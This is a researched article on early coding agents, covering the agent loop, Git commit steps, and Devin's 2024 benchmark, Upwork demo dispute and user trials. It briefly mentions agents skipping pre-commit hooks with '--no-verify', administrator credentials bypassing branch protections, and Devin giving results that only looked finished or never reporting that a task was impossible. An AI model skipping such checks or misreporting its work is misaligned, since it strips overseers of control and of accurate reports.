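# Early coding agents on routine software tasks: speed, reliability and expected improvement

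## What a coding agent does and what a commit involves

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop. The model issues a command, a program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model issues the next command, with no person approving each step. The first such systems appeared between 2023 and early 2025. They could carry out tasks of many steps, such as finding and fixing a bug in an unfamiliar project, but they were slow and often failed, sometimes on chores that a programmer does several times a day, such as making a commit, which records a set of changes in a project's history. Forecasts of how quickly agents would improve varied, and by late 2026 they could be compared with actual progress.

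### Completion, chat and the agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of a model that receives the half-written first line of a Python function for downloading a file and supplies the rest. This is called code completion, and it is how the first coding assistants in text editors worked. They proposed the next few lines as the programmer typed, and the programmer kept or discarded them.

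Chat applies the same mechanism to a conversation. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the entire conversation with each new user message. The model also has no direct access to the project, so a user who wants help with a bug has to paste in the code, copy out the suggestion, run it, and paste back any error message.

In a coding agent, a program called the harness takes over the copying and running. It gives the model a description of the available tools and a format for requesting them. The most powerful tool runs any command in a terminal. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the harness runs the requested tool and adds its output to the context, which is the text the model receives at the next step. In *What is agentic engineering?*, Willison summarizes the definition as "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

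Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the sequence for Codex CLI, the terminal agent that he works on at OpenAI:

1. The harness assembles a first prompt from general instructions, the list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and the user's request.
2. The model returns either a tool request or a message addressed to the user.
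3. If it is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again.
4. If it is a message, the loop stops and control goes back to the user.

A step is one round of this loop, from the model's choice of action to the returned result. Bolin notes that a single instruction can lead to hundreds of tool requests. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message, which may ask the user a question or report that the work is finished, but nothing in the loop itself checks that the report is true.

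Each step adds text to the context, and every model has a limit on how much it can take in at once. Harnesses stay under the limit by removing material. In an early version of Codex CLI, the user had to type a command to replace the conversation with a summary; by January 2026 the harness did so automatically once the text passed a set length. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an older research system, built at Princeton University, that kept the last five command outputs in full and replaced each earlier one with a single line stating how many lines were missing.

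SWE-agent's loop was stricter than the one in Codex CLI. At each step the model had to write one short passage of reasoning and exactly one command, then wait. If its output broke this format, the harness returned an error message, and three malformed outputs in a row ended the run. The model normally finished by running a command called "submit". If model fees passed four dollars, the harness submitted whatever edits existed at that point.

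Much of the harness was made up of small features that made results easier for the model to use. The file viewer showed at most 100 lines at a time. If a search found more than 50 results, the harness showed none of them and suggested a narrower search. The editor checked the syntax of Python files and discarded any edit that introduced an error. Many terminal commands print nothing when they succeed, and the model tended to run needless commands afterwards to find out what had happened, so the harness added a sentence confirming that the command had run.

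### A small repair, step by step

Yang and colleagues print several runs in full. One concerns requests, a Python library for sending requests to web servers. A user had reported that when the name of the request method, such as GET, arrived as raw bytes, the library turned it into a string with an extra letter b and a pair of quotation marks, and the server returned "404 Not Found".

The agent searched for the file named in the report, found two copies, and opened the one outside the build directory. The faulty line was not among the first 100, so the agent searched the file for the function the report mentioned and jumped to line 428. There it inserted a comment and two lines of code that convert bytes to ordinary text. It wrote and ran a short script that sent a request with a bytes method, got a success code, deleted the script and submitted the repair. The repair passed the project's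 tests.

The run was good but had two flaws. The prompt advised reproducing the bug before changing the code, but the agent wrote its script for this only after the edit, so it never saw the failure. The library also had a function for this conversion, which the human developers used in their fix, but the agent wrote its own.

The model receives error messages the same way it receives successful results. In another of the printed runs, the agent searched a project for the text "--notes", and the underlying search program read the two dashes as the start of an option and rejected them. The agent said it would put the term in quotation marks, but it resent the same command, which already had them, and got the same error. After that one wasted step, it searched for "notes" and found what it needed.

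SWE-agent finished by submitting a patch, a text listing of the lines added and removed. This was enough for a research test, but it was not a commit, and the other developers of the requests library would not yet have had the repair.

### From an edit to a shared change

Most software projects record their history with Git, a version-control program. A repository contains a project's files and that history. In *Using Git with coding agents*, Willison describes a commit as a timestamped bundle of changes to one or more files, with an author's name and a message explaining the changes. A branch is a separate line of commits where someone can try out changes without affecting the main line. A remote is a copy of the repository on another machine, usually one that the whole team can reach. GitHub is the most popular service for hosting remotes.

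To share the three lines added to requests with everyone else, an agent first runs "git status", which shows the state of the files and the name of the current branch. The test script may still be there, or there may be half-finished edits that belong to somebody else's work. The repository may be on the main branch when the team expects a separate one, or on no branch at all, which is called a detached HEAD. According to Git's manual, a commit made in that state goes through but no branch moves forward to include it, so the work is easy to lose track of. An unexpected branch is an awkward problem for an agent because every command can succeed even though the change ends up in the wrong place.

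The user next chooses which changes to commit by placing them in a holding area called the index, with the command "git add". This step is needed even for files that Git already tracks. The "-a" option of the commit command automatically includes every modified or deleted file but leaves out new ones. An agent can therefore easily commit too much or too little. If it adds everything, it records its own scratch files, and if it relies on "-a", it can record a fix without the new test that goes with it.

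The next step is to run the project's tests, which may take seconds or most of an hour. On a fresh machine, they may not start until someone installs the packages they depend on. Many teams also attach automatic checks to the commit command. Git's manual page on hooks describes the pre-commit hook, a script that runs before Git takes the message or creates the commit. If the script reports a failure, Git abandons the commit. The sample hook that comes with Git checks for minor problems such as spaces at the end of a line, but a team can add any check it likes. An agent told to commit can get past a failing check either by fixing the fault or by using the "--no-verify" option to skip the hook.

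Writing the commit message is easy for a person but can be a problem for an agent. NIST's *Tracking Changes*, a lesson for beginners, recommends a first line of fewer than 50 characters, then a blank line and any further explanation. With the "-m" option, the message is part of the command itself. Without it, Git opens a text editor and waits for the user to write the message, save it and close the editor. If an agent's harness can only run a command and collect its output, the agent can't type into the editor, so the command either fails or hangs until it times out. For this reason, SWE-agent's prompt included an instruction not to start interactive programs, such as the editor vim.

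The commit itself takes a fraction of a second, but Git needs a name and an email address to identify who is making it. Git looks for these in its settings and, if they are missing, tries to construct them from the computer's user name and network name. This can fail on a newly created machine, and Git then stops with an error saying that the user must configure an identity. A programmer encounters this error once per computer, but an agent that starts every task on a clean virtual machine can encounter it every time unless the harness's developer filled in the settings beforehand.

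The commit stays on one machine until "git push" sends it to the remote, which requires credentials with write access. The push fails if a colleague has pushed to the same branch in the meantime. The developer must then fetch the colleague's commits and combine them with the local ones, either by merging or by a rebase, which rewrites the local commits so that they start from the newer point. If both people changed the same lines, Git cannot combine the changes automatically and reports a merge conflict. Somebody must then decide what the text should be.

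An agent with write permission may still be unable to change some branches. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a repository's administrators can require that changes to an important branch come from certain people, consist of commits with verified signatures, or go through a pull request, which is a proposal to merge commits into the project. By default these rules do not apply to administrators, so an agent using an administrator's credentials may be able to make changes that would be blocked under an ordinary account.

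The last stage begins with a pull request. Reviewers comment on it, and GitHub runs status checks such as builds and tests. On a protected branch, the required checks must finish as successful, skipped or neutral, and the required number of reviewers must approve. Under stricter settings, the branch must also contain the latest version of the main branch before it can merge, and a later push that alters the proposed changes cancels existing approvals. An agent that pushes a small correction in response to a reviewer may therefore need to have its pull request approved again.

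"Make a commit" is therefore an ambiguous instruction. It can mean running a single command. Willison notes that an agent told to commit will usually run "git commit" with a message. Nothing else is needed if someone has already selected the files, set the identity and fixed any problems found by the checks. But the instruction can also mean getting a change into the shared project, which includes the tests, the push, the pull request and perhaps a day's wait for a reviewer. A statement that an agent needed an hour for a commit is not very informative unless we know which of these jobs it had and what state the repository was in. Even the single command can become a long task if a hook fails and the agent starts fixing the cause.

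### A short chronology

Loops of this kind became widely known in the spring of 2023 through AutoGPT, an open-source program that used OpenAI's GPT-4. The program gave the model a user's goal and had it break the goal into smaller tasks. It then carried out the actions the model proposed and fed back the results. AutoGPT was a general-purpose experiment, and programming was one of its many uses.

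Systems built specifically for software development followed in 2024. On 12 March, Scott Wu announced Devin, a commercial agent from the start-up Cognition that had a terminal, a code editor and a web browser inside an isolated computing environment (*Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, 2024). The SWE-agent paper came out in May, with publicly available code.

In 2025, coding agents moved into the developer's own terminal. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February, and OpenAI followed with Codex CLI in April. A terminal agent works in the developer's existing folder, where a Git identity and credentials are usually already set up. The folder may also contain the developer's unfinished edits, which a clean virtual machine would not.

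By March 2026 coding agents were an established kind of tool, and Willison listed Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Google's Gemini CLI as popular examples. His advice on Git seems to come from daily work. He used to insist on writing his own commit messages but now generally leaves them to the agent. He says he also asks the agent "surprisingly often" to fix problems left by a rebase that went wrong.

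## Devin in 2024: the company's test and users' trials

Devin is a good case for judging the agents of 2024 because its maker, Cognition, published a benchmark result along with the test conditions, and over the next ten months people outside the company reported what happened when they gave Devin their own work. The company's result and the outside reports agree more than one would expect from the public dispute over Devin.

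### The benchmark result

Cognition published its result three days after the launch, in its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024). SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct change must pass. Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of them, and it resolved 79 of 570, or 13.86%. The best earlier results were 1.96% among systems that had to find the right files themselves, and 4.80% for Anthropic's Claude 2, which was told which files to edit.

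With a sample of 570 issues, chance could move the rate by about three percentage points either way, too little to explain Devin's lead. Much of the lead may come from the agent loop, which let Devin search the project, run code and revise its work. The older models wrote a change in one pass, without feedback on whether it worked. Cognition acknowledged that neither of the older settings was strictly comparable with its own.

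Each run began with a standard prompt that contained the text of the issue and asked Devin to edit the code. Devin received no further messages and no hint about which files to change. Cognition set up the project's Python environment beforehand. It also deleted every later commit from the repository's history and removed the Git remote, so that Devin could not find the real fix in the history or fetch it with "git pull". Each run was limited to 45 minutes, though Devin could stop sooner.

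When a run ended, Cognition restored the original test files in case Devin had altered them, collected the remaining edits as a patch, and ran the benchmark's tests, all of which had to pass.

These conditions left out most of the work between editing code and sharing the change. Devin did not have to install the project's packages, choose files to commit, write a commit message or push anything, because the scoring script collected whatever edits it found in the folder. The 13.86% is the share of faults Devin repaired in projects that somebody else had already prepared, so it does not show how well Devin handled Git.

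Cognition also reported that 72% of the successful runs, or about 57 of the 79, took more than ten minutes. The company took this as a sign that Devin succeeded because it could try something, look at the result and try again. That inference is weak, since long successful runs would also be common if Devin were slow. A better test would compare Devin with a version that could not run the code. As for speed, most successful repairs took between ten and 45 minutes on a machine that was already set up.

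The individual runs that Cognition describes are better evidence that feedback helped. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, included a suggestion to add a line at a particular place. Devin put it exactly there, although the line used a variable that did not yet exist. A system that wrote its answer in one pass would have submitted this broken version. Devin then added the test code from the issue, ran it, got errors, corrected the line and ran the test again successfully.

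Some of Devin's failed attempts were nearly correct, and others were far off. Another scikit-learn issue asked for a new option in all the functions that load example datasets. Devin added it to several of them but missed two, so the tests failed and the issue counted as unresolved. An issue in SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, required changes to how the program compares rounded-down and rounded-up numbers with other quantities. Devin edited the wrong part of the code, and even there it changed only one of the four comparison operators.

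In a further experiment, Cognition gave Devin the benchmark's tests along with the issue, and the success rate rose to 23% on a sample of 100. Cognition warned against comparing this with other SWE-bench results, and the small sample gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. One of the newly solved issues, in the web framework Django, exposed a flaw in the benchmark. Its test required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the issue, so at least some failures in the main run were not Devin's fault. Still, Devin failed on more than three quarters of the sample even when it could run the tests as often as it liked.

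Cognition itself raised two possible objections to the test. The models underneath Devin had seen code from these popular projects in training, though so had the older models. An agent with internet access might also look up the published fix, so Cognition's staff read through the successful runs to make sure that Devin had not done this. The company released its evaluation code and Devin's edits so that others could check the scoring.

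### The Upwork demonstration

A video of Devin attracted more argument than the benchmark. Cognition claimed at the launch that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work (quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*). The video showed Devin working on one of these jobs, which involved a public repository of models for detecting road damage.

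80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the client's three-sentence advertisement. The client first said that he wanted to run the models in the repository. He then said that he would pay for detailed instructions for doing so on an EC2 instance, a server that Amazon rents out by the hour, and asked for an estimate. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence and told it to "figure it out".

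About a month after the launch, Carl Brown, a developer with 35 years' experience who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, criticized the video in detail. He said a person doing this job would first have had to ask the client some questions. The finished instructions would have covered which server and operating system to choose, how to install four-year-old software, and how to get the client's data onto the machine and the results off it. Devin asked no questions and wrote no such instructions.

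Brown needed 36 minutes for the task, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed, according to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*. It is unclear what the 36 minutes covered. Gun.io, which supplies human developers and so has an interest in the matter, quotes Brown in *Can Devin ai actually replace web developers?* (2024) as saying that to replicate Devin's results he only had to set up a cloud machine with the right hardware and run "literally two commands with the right paths". By that account, he timed himself getting the models to run, which is what Devin had done. 80 Level gives the time as about 30 minutes and says he answered the client's real question, which would mean writing the instructions. The difference may be small, since someone who has just set up a machine by hand can probably write down the steps fairly quickly, but Brown's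 own words support only the claim that he got the models to run in that time.

The six-hour figure is also approximate. It comes from timestamps in the video's chat window, which show when messages appeared, so it may include time when Devin was idle. In *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Cognition co-founder Walden Yan recalled that in the early days a machine that had been switched off could take about ten minutes to come back. Brown had also studied the video before he started and knew where the difficulties lay. Nobody has timed a person and Devin on the same job from the same starting point, so the comparison of 36 minutes with six hours suggests only that Devin was several times slower than an expert who already knew what to do.

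Apart from the timing, Brown objected to the content of the video. It appears to show Devin finding and fixing errors in the client's code, but Brown checked the repository and found that the faulty file was not in it. Devin had written the file and then repaired its own mistakes. The original code needed two commands and no such repairs. A search for "road damage" was also visible on screen, which suggests that Cognition had picked a job that suited Devin. 80 Level remarks, however, that companies often choose their examples for promotional material.

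Felipe, the YouTube creator who had posted the job, published his own video on what Devin got wrong. Cognition had not responded to a request for comment when ITPro ran its article in 2025. Brown thought Devin could do impressive things and said he wished the company had "been truthful and took the win". The evidence favours him on the central point. Cognition's video shows an agent getting some old models to run without a person operating the computer, which was unusual in March 2024, but it does not show Devin completing the job the client had advertised.

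### Answer.AI's twenty tasks

The most detailed user trial came from Answer.AI, a small research and development lab whose staff regularly try out AI tools for programmers. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) gave Devin 20 tasks through Slack, a workplace chat program, and *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* gives a verdict and a short account of each. Devin succeeded at three tasks and failed at 14, and the other three were inconclusive.

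| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The first task was to copy data from Notion, a note-taking and database service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation for both services. It could not create the Google credentials itself, so it told the tester which menus to open and which buttons to click. The script was wordier than necessary, but it produced a correctly formatted sheet, and Devin sent the tester a link to it. The job took about an hour, which is long for a script of this kind, but it needed only a few minutes of the tester's time. He thought the menu directions alone had saved him a good deal of reading.

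A tester asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, so that they could share a database during testing. Railway does not allow this. Left alone, Devin spent more than a day trying approaches, some of which relied on Railway features that do not exist, and never reported that the request was impossible. The testers graded the task inconclusive because the request was impossible. That grade seems generous, since a programmer would be expected to read the documentation and report the problem, probably within the hour, and the tester would then have changed the plan.

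A third task comes close to the routine work described earlier. The tester asked Devin to review a blog post and propose improvements in a pull request. The blog ran on Quarto, a program that turns text files into web pages. Each post needs a block of settings at the top, called front matter, and the project had other conventions that Devin could have picked up from the existing posts. Devin got these wrong and broke the post's formatting, and the testers recorded a failure. The problem was the content of the change, and they do not mention any trouble with Git. The tester believed the same job would have worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, where the user sees and corrects each edit.

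The failure that took the most hands-on time was a feature for an existing application. The feature was meant to compare the values a user typed in with values stored in a database from earlier runs, and to show a message if they conflicted. The tester spent several hours working through Devin's attempts before he gave up and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

Some of the other failures looked like successes at first. Devin sent a link to a web page meant to demonstrate a custom colour theme, and the page looked good. When the tester tried to modify the theme, nothing changed, because the page's colours came from the default theme. Devin also assembled documentation files that seemed complete until the tester read them closely. It had ignored his instructions about format and added a new software package to the project, which already used one for the same purpose. Isaac Flath,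 one of the testers, said the first result typically seemed to need only a few adjustments, but these kept multiplying until he would have been better off starting from scratch.

The grades involve judgement, which sometimes favoured Devin. A stricter grader would count two successes instead of three, because the code from one task, researching how to build a bot for the chat service Discord, was not entirely correct. The tester was satisfied because he had mostly wanted a general idea of the approach.

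The testers' biggest complaint was that they could not predict which tasks would work. Tasks that resembled the early successes later failed. In the table, none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded, compared with three of the other 11, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. At least three of the five failed changes to existing projects had a common cause. They involved nbdev, a tool for building Python software out of notebooks, which Answer.AI relies on heavily and which Devin never managed to use properly despite having its documentation. A company with more conventional projects might have seen fewer failures of this kind, though not necessarily none, because many companies have in-house tools that outsiders don't know.

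### Other users

Some early accounts were more favorable. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had access within days of the launch. In a post on 15 March 2024, which FavTutor reproduces, he wrote that Devin was slow and often broke but gave a first idea of what an agent could do. He had asked it for a map of American airports with travel times. Devin found data sources and set up a web application for the map without him having to watch.

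In May, Every's *Coding With Devin* (2024) gave the first impressions of a writer who had set up four copies of Devin at his media company and used them for about a week. He assigned them small bugs he had never got round to fixing and the first version of an app he had been thinking about. They asked him for passwords and coding conventions, much as new colleagues would, and he could watch their screens and step in when one got stuck. He found Devin "almost impossibly futuristic and oddly familiar at the same time". When he checked his phone at three in the morning, all four were still coding.

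He took that as a sign of hard work, and it may have been. But Devin would have looked just as busy at three in the morning on Answer.AI's Railway task, where it was stuck. An agent produces a steady stream of commands whether or not it is making progress, and after a week with a new tool it is hard to know how often it is stuck.

The writer and podcast host swyx also tried Devin that spring. In *Cognition*, an essay on why he later joined the company, he recalls that people attacked him for leaning positive when they only wanted to discuss the Upwork video. He adds that he gave Cognition plenty of criticism in private. He now has a stake in the company, but his recollection suggests that the video dominated public discussion at a time when few people could test the product.

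Cognition opened Devin to the public in December 2024, and an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI subscribed on the first day. *Testing Devin* (tuliren, 2024) describes the ten tasks he gave it on the company's chat application, from small interface changes to a reorganization of server code. Devin fully completed one task, which the engineer called the simplest of the ten. It wrote a stand-in for the database connection so that tests could run without a real database, and he merged the pull request unchanged. On a second task, Devin produced a usable draft, but halfway through the engineer thought of a better design and finished the work himself because the design was too much trouble to explain. The other eight tasks either never reached a working pull request or did not solve the problem, even after several rounds of correction.

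The ten tasks cost $212 in all, about $21 each. The engineer could merge only one of the changes unaltered, so that change effectively cost him $212. Even at that price, he considered Devin far cheaper than his own labor, but he objected that it could not do the job. He got better results faster by working directly with Claude and correcting it as he went.

### How far the evidence goes

Devin succeeded on 15% of tasks in Answer.AI's trial, 10% in tuliren's, and just under 14% in Cognition's own test. The rates are close partly by chance, because the three tests measured different things. Cognition gave Devin a time limit and no human help, and counted a change as a success if it passed the tests. The users could keep correcting Devin for as long as they were willing, but a result counted only if they wanted it. Still, anyone who had read Cognition's technical report would have expected Devin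 to fail at most of the tasks people gave it. The users were disappointed because the launch claims went beyond what that report showed.

The user trials are too small to establish Devin's success rate. Even if Answer.AI's 20 tasks had been drawn at random from everything people might ask of Devin, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The testers instead chose tasks they needed or were curious about, and several depended on their own unusual tools. The favourable accounts also have a selection problem, since only a limited group had access in the spring of 2024. They were first impressions after a few days, which gave users little time to find hidden faults.

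Results also depended on how people used Devin. According to ITPro's summary, the company advised users to start with simple bugs, assign work they already knew how to do, tell Devin how to check its results, and split large jobs into pieces of less than three hours. Devin's higher success rate when it had tests fits this advice. But Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI said he could do such small, well-defined tasks faster himself. Checking his claim would require data on users' hands-on time, which none of these trials recorded systematically.

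The comparisons with Cursor and Claude are less well supported than the verdicts on Devin. Husain and colleagues finished one task that Devin had failed, uploading made-up test data to a monitoring service, by working step by step in Cursor. But they did not run all 20 tasks both ways, and they had already learned from Devin's failure when they turned to Cursor. All of this evidence covers one product over about ten months, so it does not show how other agents of the time would have done.

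Cognition reports that Devin had changed greatly by 2026. In the Latent Space interview, the host said that Devin's share of commits in the company's own repositories rose from 16% in January to 80% in March. In May, Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reported that Devin accounted for 89% of the code that the company's engineers commit. These figures are self-reported, and the host, swyx, has a financial stake in Cognition. A share of commits also leaves out the attempts that people threw away.

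## Why a short task could take an agent an hour

A total such as the hour that Devin spent on Answer.AI's spreadsheet script does not show where the time went. An agent's running time, from the instruction to its last action, breaks down as follows:

running time = (reading time + writing time + command time, added up over all steps) + time spent waiting for a person

In each step, the model spends time reading and writing. Command time is how long the harness takes to run the command and collect the result. If the agent abandons an approach and starts again, the steps it has already taken still count toward the total time.

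The times add up because the model cannot choose its next command until it has the result of the last one. A harness can run several commands at once, but only if the model can name them all in advance. *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, reports that only 15–25% of commands in two benchmarks, one of them SWE-bench, could have run alongside the previous command.

### Model time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing, it processes the tokens in its context, many at once, so reading takes little time per token. Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time, and each depends on the ones before it.

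In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers, recorded between September 2025 and June 2026. The median step produced 214 tokens and took the model 4.9 seconds. The median speed, measured from the arrival of the input to the end of the output, was about 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex. At those speeds, a step in which the model writes 2,000 tokens takes 43 to 59 seconds.

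Many models also write out their reasoning before each command, and these tokens take just as long to generate as the others. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two openly available models, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, with reasoning on and off. When it was on, reasoning made up between 29% and 68% of what the models wrote, depending on the model and the benchmark.

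Reasoning makes each step slower, but it can save steps. On a benchmark of data-analysis tasks, Gemma took 18 steps on average with reasoning and 109 without. Much of the difference came from failed edits. Without reasoning, Gemma tried 2,757 edits across the benchmark and 95% failed, often because it was retrying an edit that had just failed. One run took 786 steps. The effect was much smaller for Qwen, so reasoning does not always save enough steps to make up for the extra time each one takes.

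### Why later steps take longer

The context grows with every step, so the model has more to read each time. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, the context typically grew by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step. If it started empty and grew by 1,750 tokens per step, it would contain 105,000 tokens by step 60. If the model read the whole context again at every step, it would process 1,750 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) tokens over the run, or about 3.2 million. This total grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it.

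Model providers avoid most of this work with a prefix cache. The server stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so at the next step the model processes only the new text. With a perfect cache, the model would read 105,000 tokens in the 60-step run instead of 3.2 million. In real use, the cache supplied 95.7% of the input tokens, according to Zhu and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues found that as long as the cache stayed intact, the model spent 91% to 98.6% of its time writing and the rest reading.

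Some earlier agents slowed down much more. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. They use the same loop as coding agents, though the tasks are different. Each prompt contained the history of every previous step, including the screenshots, and reading it took up most of the time in the main model calls. A step late in a run could take three times as long as one at the beginning. The paper lists prefix caching and compressing the history among the possible remedies.

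Caching removes only part of the slowdown, because the model still has to read the stored results for the whole context each time it writes a token. Codex's median speed fell from about 43 tokens a second with a short context to about 29 with a context of 185,000 tokens. Claude's stayed near 50 at most context lengths and fell to about 43 at around 740,000 tokens. Speeds also varied widely between steps with equally long contexts. Zhu and colleagues think the model version and the state of the provider's servers probably explain some of this variation.

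The cache also takes up memory, and a busy server may have to delete it. Yuan and colleagues tested this by running more and more agents on the same machine. With 15 agents, the cache supplied 99% of the input and each agent received about 30 tokens a second. With 25, the cached share dropped to 19% and the speed to about 10 tokens a second. Dividing the same total output among 25 agents would still have given each about 18 tokens a second, but the server used the rest of its capacity to reread input that was no longer cached.

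A pause can have a similar effect on a single agent. In the developers' logs, the cache supplied 97.5% of the input when a step followed a command, but only 84.4% when it followed a message from the user. The server may delete the stored results while the user is reading and replying. If it does, the agent has to reread a long input at the start of its next step.

### Commands, waiting and repeated attempts

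Most commands finish almost immediately. The median in the developers' logs was 0.3 seconds, as expected for opening a file or listing a folder. But Zhu and colleagues report that the 4% of calls lasting more than a minute made up 85% of total call time. Test suites, builds and installations can easily take this long. The 85% is not all computing, because the logs also count questions to the user and work handed to a second agent as tool calls.

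The share of running time spent on commands varies widely with the setting. In the developers' logs, commands took about 60% of the time between a request and the final answer. *TomasuLLM* (2026) gives 35% for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for faulty tasks. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the share was between 2% and 29%. They ran their own models on two graphics processors, and slower model responses may have lowered the share spent on commands. Real projects may also have slower builds and tests than benchmark tasks. A developer whose tests take 20 minutes will therefore notice a faster model much less than the benchmark figures suggest.

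Waiting for a person can take longer than everything else. An agent may stop to ask for permission to run a command or to ask a question about the task. For most of its commands, Codex records both the execution time and the time from request to result, and 18.6% of the combined request-to-result time fell outside execution. Zhu and colleagues suspect that permission requests explain the longest of these gaps.

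Far more waiting happens between requests, when the agent has finished and the developer has not yet replied. The average session in the logs stayed open for 8.2 hours, but the model worked for 16 minutes and commands ran for about 24 minutes.

Repeated attempts add whole steps, and a stuck agent can add many. Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent asked to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. The main model correctly chose to click on the list of search engines in the settings, but the smaller model that converted its instructions into screen coordinates kept clicking near the tabs at the top of the window. Each time, the main model detected that nothing had changed and issued the same instruction again. This loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47, and the agent ran out of steps without changing the setting. In this agent's failed runs of more than 50 steps,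 such loops wasted 66% of the steps.

### A constructed example of an hour-long commit

The following example is constructed. It does not describe a real run, and its round numbers only serve to show the arithmetic.

An agent is told to commit some code it has finished editing. The pre-commit hook rejects the change because of a formatting error. The agent fixes the formatting, and the hook then fails because a package is missing. The agent installs the wrong version, reads the error messages, removes the package and tries another. The hook passes after 60 steps. By then the agent has also run the full test suite once and waited for a developer to approve an installation.

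| Part | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Model time | 60 steps × 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Ordinary commands | 60 steps × 15 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Full test suite | one run | 20 minutes |
| Waiting for approval | one wait | 5 minutes |
| Total | | 60 minutes |

Now suppose the packages are installed and the hook passes the first time. The agent checks the state of the repository, looks at the changes, selects the files, writes a message, commits, and confirms that the commit exists. This takes eight steps of six seconds each, including model and command time, for a total of 48 seconds.

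Without the test run and the wait, the slow commit still takes 35 minutes, about 44 times as long as the quick one. It has 7.5 times as many steps, and each step takes nearly six times as long. Cutting the time per step from 35 seconds to six would bring the total down to six minutes. Cutting the number of steps from 60 to eight instead would bring it down to four minutes and 40 seconds, so the number of steps matters slightly more than their speed in this example.

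Doubling the model's speed would save ten minutes of the hour. Halving the number of steps would save 17.5 minutes, almost as much as the 20 minutes saved if the model answered instantly. Neither change would shorten the test run. If the team requires the full suite before every commit, the commit that would otherwise take 48 seconds takes almost 21 minutes.

Six seconds per step is close to what developers experienced in 2025 and 2026, when the model took a median of 4.9 seconds per step and the commands usually took far less than a second. Sixty steps would be unusual for a single request. In the same logs, nine out of ten requests needed no more than about 20 steps after the first, although one in a hundred needed more than 86.

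### Running times in 2024 and early 2025

*You Name It, I Run It* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) provides the best measured parallel to the slow commit. It describes ExecutionAgent, an agent that must install a software project and run its tests without help. Cognition did this preparation for Devin in its SWE-bench test. The trial covered 50 open-source projects in 14 programming languages.

ExecutionAgent first collected general advice on the project's language, looked for existing build scripts and searched the web for installation instructions. It could then use up to 40 commands to get the tests running. If it failed, it could start again with notes on what had gone wrong, for a maximum of three attempts and 120 commands. It called a model twice at each step, once to choose a command and once to summarize the output.

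The agent ran the tests of 33 projects and took 74 minutes per project on average. The machine was working on five projects at once, so a project run alone might have gone faster. Some of the projects were also very large. Guava, a Java library, has more than 857,000 test cases, and nobody could install and test such a project in a couple of minutes.

The finished installation scripts needed only about 16 commands on average, and much of the agent's other work went into finding them. Bouzenia and Pradel read through the runs and found that the agent often repeated its mistakes. It would try "sudo", a command for acting as administrator, on a system that did not have it, correct itself after the error, and make the same mistake a few commands later. It also installed new versions of compilers without making them the default, found that the old version was still active, and repeated the cycle.

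Failed projects cost an average of $0.34 in model fees, compared with $0.10 for successful ones, because the agent kept trying until it used up its allowance. These failures probably also raised the average running time. The harness design greatly affected the outcome. AutoGPT, with the same model and step limit, ran the tests of only four of the 50 projects.

Cognition's figures for Devin are more favourable but much harder to check. *Devin is now generally available*, the company's December 2024 announcement, recommended limiting sessions to three hours. This suggests that sessions of several hours happened often enough to need a warning. It does not show that Devin normally worked for that long, because sessions can include long waits for the user.

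Two months later, Cognition's *Devin February '25 Product Update* (2025) reported that Devin spent an average of about 7.8 minutes on "junior developer tasks". The company said Devin was about twice as fast as in October 2024, which would make the earlier average roughly 15 minutes. Both figures come from internal tests. Cognition did not publish the tasks, the success rate or the range of times, and an agent can lower its average by giving up sooner.

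The changes Cognition describes make a large gain plausible, and most of them are unrelated to the speed of the model. Devin could now open several files, run a command and look at the browser in a single step. It could edit many files in parallel, and at the start of a session it installed only the packages for the repositories it needed. Cognition also said that Devin was less likely to get into a loop when an automatic check failed, and such a loop is what makes the constructed commit so slow.

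For the size of their tasks, the desktop agents in *OSWorld-Human* were slower than either of these coding agents. Abhyankar and colleagues timed two leading open-source systems on 39 tasks. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which they estimate would take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. Calls to large models took up most of the time in both systems.

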